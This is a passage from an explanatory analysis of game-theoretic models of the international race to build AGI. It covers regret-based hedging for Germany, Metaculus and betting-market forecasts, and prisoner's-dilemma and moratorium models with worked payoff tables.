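2a > 3(1 − a)

which is true if *a* is above 0.6. How the remaining probability divides between a neutral and an adversary doesn't affect this comparison, because racing trails hedging by 3 points in both cases.

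The case for hedging depends on its being fairly cheap. If duplicate systems cost so much that the payoff from hedging fell below 5 when an ally was first, hedging's largest regret would be above 4, and racing or seeking an accord would be preferable. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is a hedge in this sense, and the same comparison would have to include its cost.

Under the regret method, adding an option nobody chooses can also change which of the others looks best. Suppose someone proposes fully merging Germany's AI programme and armed forces into the American ones, with a payoff of 13 if an ally comes first and 0 otherwise. The best available payoff if an ally comes first rises from 9 to 13. Hedging's maximum regret becomes 6, racing's stays at 4, and the merger's is 7. Racing now has the smallest maximum regret, although none of the original payoffs has changed. A planner who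 uses this method should therefore include only options that the government could adopt.

Loss of control would have little effect on the results of such a table. If an uncontrolled AI left Germany with 0 under every policy, all the regrets in that column would be 0. The method leaves out a disaster that no policy can reduce, which makes sense for Germany if it has little influence over how American or Chinese laboratories work. The United States can't use the table in the same way, because its policy affects who comes first and how likely the leader is to keep control. It needs the formula, or a model that includes its rival's reaction.

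### Who do forecasters expect to be first?

There are few public forecasts of which country will build AGI first, and the closest substitutes are about companies. In *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, for a total of 74% across the three American companies. With the invented payoffs, that would be enough for Germany to prefer racing to hedging, as long as it could count on the United States to act as an ally.

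The only odds by country come from a small play-money betting market, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* Traders bet on where AI will first make real output grow at an annual rate of more than 30%. They gave the United States 38%, China 22%, Singapore 6%, Britain and India 5% each, the European Union and Switzerland 3% each, Canada 2% and South Korea 1.2%. The odds for the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU add up to 48%, which is below 60%, so Germany should hedge.

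The two forecasts differ partly because they define "first" differently. An American company could build AGI while the resulting growth appears in another country, and a small economy like Singapore's can reach 30% growth more easily because a single industry can raise the national total. The market also has few traders and no real money at stake, so it would be odd to base a national strategy on it. The Metaculus question doesn't cover whether Germany would get access, which is what the German planner needs to know.

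Two other Metaculus questions affect who counts as the leader. In *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...?*, 69 forecasters gave a 12% chance that the group will belong to a nationalised organisation, so they expected a private developer. In the second, the median forecast for the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence was about 28 months, with a range from 8 to 117. That is four times China's present lag of about seven months. The first country to reach AGI could therefore be second to superintelligence, so *p* needs a separate estimate for each.

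### Three models of the race

The formula treats *p* as the result of one government's choice, but the other government is choosing too. Analysts can account for this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline pace of development or a faster one that neglects risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The country that develops it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *k*, which covers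 misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, are:

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to the baseline | 7, 7 | 5.2 − k, 8.8 − k |
| US accelerates | 8.8 − k, 5.2 − k | 7 − k, 7 − k |

If *k* is 1, accelerating is better for each country whatever the other does. Both end up with 6, although both could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *k* is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.8, so it would rather keep to the baseline as long as its rival does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

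(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > k

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, here 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Even a catastrophic *k* doesn't guarantee restraint, because once one country accelerates, both face the full danger anyway, and the other can still improve its chance of being first by accelerating too. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one, a country might stay cautious even when its rival didn't.

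In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. In this version, restraint, including under an agreement, is easier to sustain if AGI seems unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development yields a lot while they wait. With *k* = 1, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 0.8 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, careful development has to yield only about 0.09 a year more than accelerating alone to offset that advantage (0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9). If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 0.8 a year more.

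When the game repeats, each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration and neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

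Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, is less hopeful that repeated play leads to cooperation. Root models the United States and China, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only in the last version, which adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that shared danger makes restraint more attractive, but their results for repeated play differ, so repetition alone can't be relied on to produce restraint.

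In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. They model a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which means a loss of *C* for both states. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. The model also includes uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

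Roussel and colleagues derive the value of *C* at which each state switches from racing to pausing. For a laggard whose rival is pausing, it is

C = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × P − 1

Here σ is the technological uncertainty, and *P* is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. If *W* is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, σ is 0.1 and *P* is 0.88, the laggard pauses once *C* exceeds about 3.6. It must therefore consider the catastrophe 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Applying this formula and the three others in the paper with the same *W* and σ gives these results:

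| Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A long lead makes it easier for both states to pause without needing to trust each other, because the frontrunner risks less by pausing. But it also creates a range in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, since racing is the laggard's only realistic chance of winning. If the winner's advantage is smaller, both states pause at lower values of *C*. When the states are level, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the upper threshold from 8.9 to 5.9.

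The model favors a moratorium in one respect, by assuming that a state that pauses can still win and that the superintelligence it then builds is always safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept that assumption of safety without a much better understanding of AI. The model also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build an unsafe system later.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a higher *C*. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is some evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how American or Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against victory. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,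 which conducted the poll and campaigns for a prohibition. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

### Putting identity back into the game

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the United States and China have the same *A*, *B* and cost, so swapping the two countries would not change any number in the table. Because the model assumes that each country would gain and lose equally, planners can't use it to judge whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Roussel and colleagues distinguish the players only by who is ahead, so a Chinese frontrunner would behave exactly like an American one with the same lead.

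These are reasonable simplifications for studying whether racing defeats its own purpose. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs as a possible extension of their model, and they are easy to add. Each country gets its own *A* and *B*, and accelerates whatever its rival does if it gains more than it loses by accelerating alone. The rival's identity mainly affects *B*, because coming second to an ally is much less bad than coming second to an adversary.

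With invented payoffs, *x* still at 0.2 and a shared cost of 2, the results might look like this:

| Country deciding | Rival | A | B | Gain from accelerating alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 10 | 2 | 2.4 | Accelerates whatever China does |
| China | United States | 10 | 6 | 1.2 | Holds back if the US does |
| United States | France | 10 | 9 | 0.3 | Holds back if France does |

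In this example, China would accept restraint, but it accelerates because it knows the United States will. The United States ends up with 4 and China with 6, whereas mutual restraint would have given them 6 and 8. The obstacle is the American fear of a Chinese victory. An agreement would have to raise the American *B* from 2 to above about 3.3, perhaps through verified limits on what any leader could do with its AI. A negotiator who assumed a symmetrical game might instead spend months trying to reassure both sides equally.

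Beijing's fears could be just as strong because, as Delaney points out, an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than an American decisive advantage. If Beijing also valued second place at 2, each country would accelerate regardless of what the other did, and limits on China alone would no longer stop the race.
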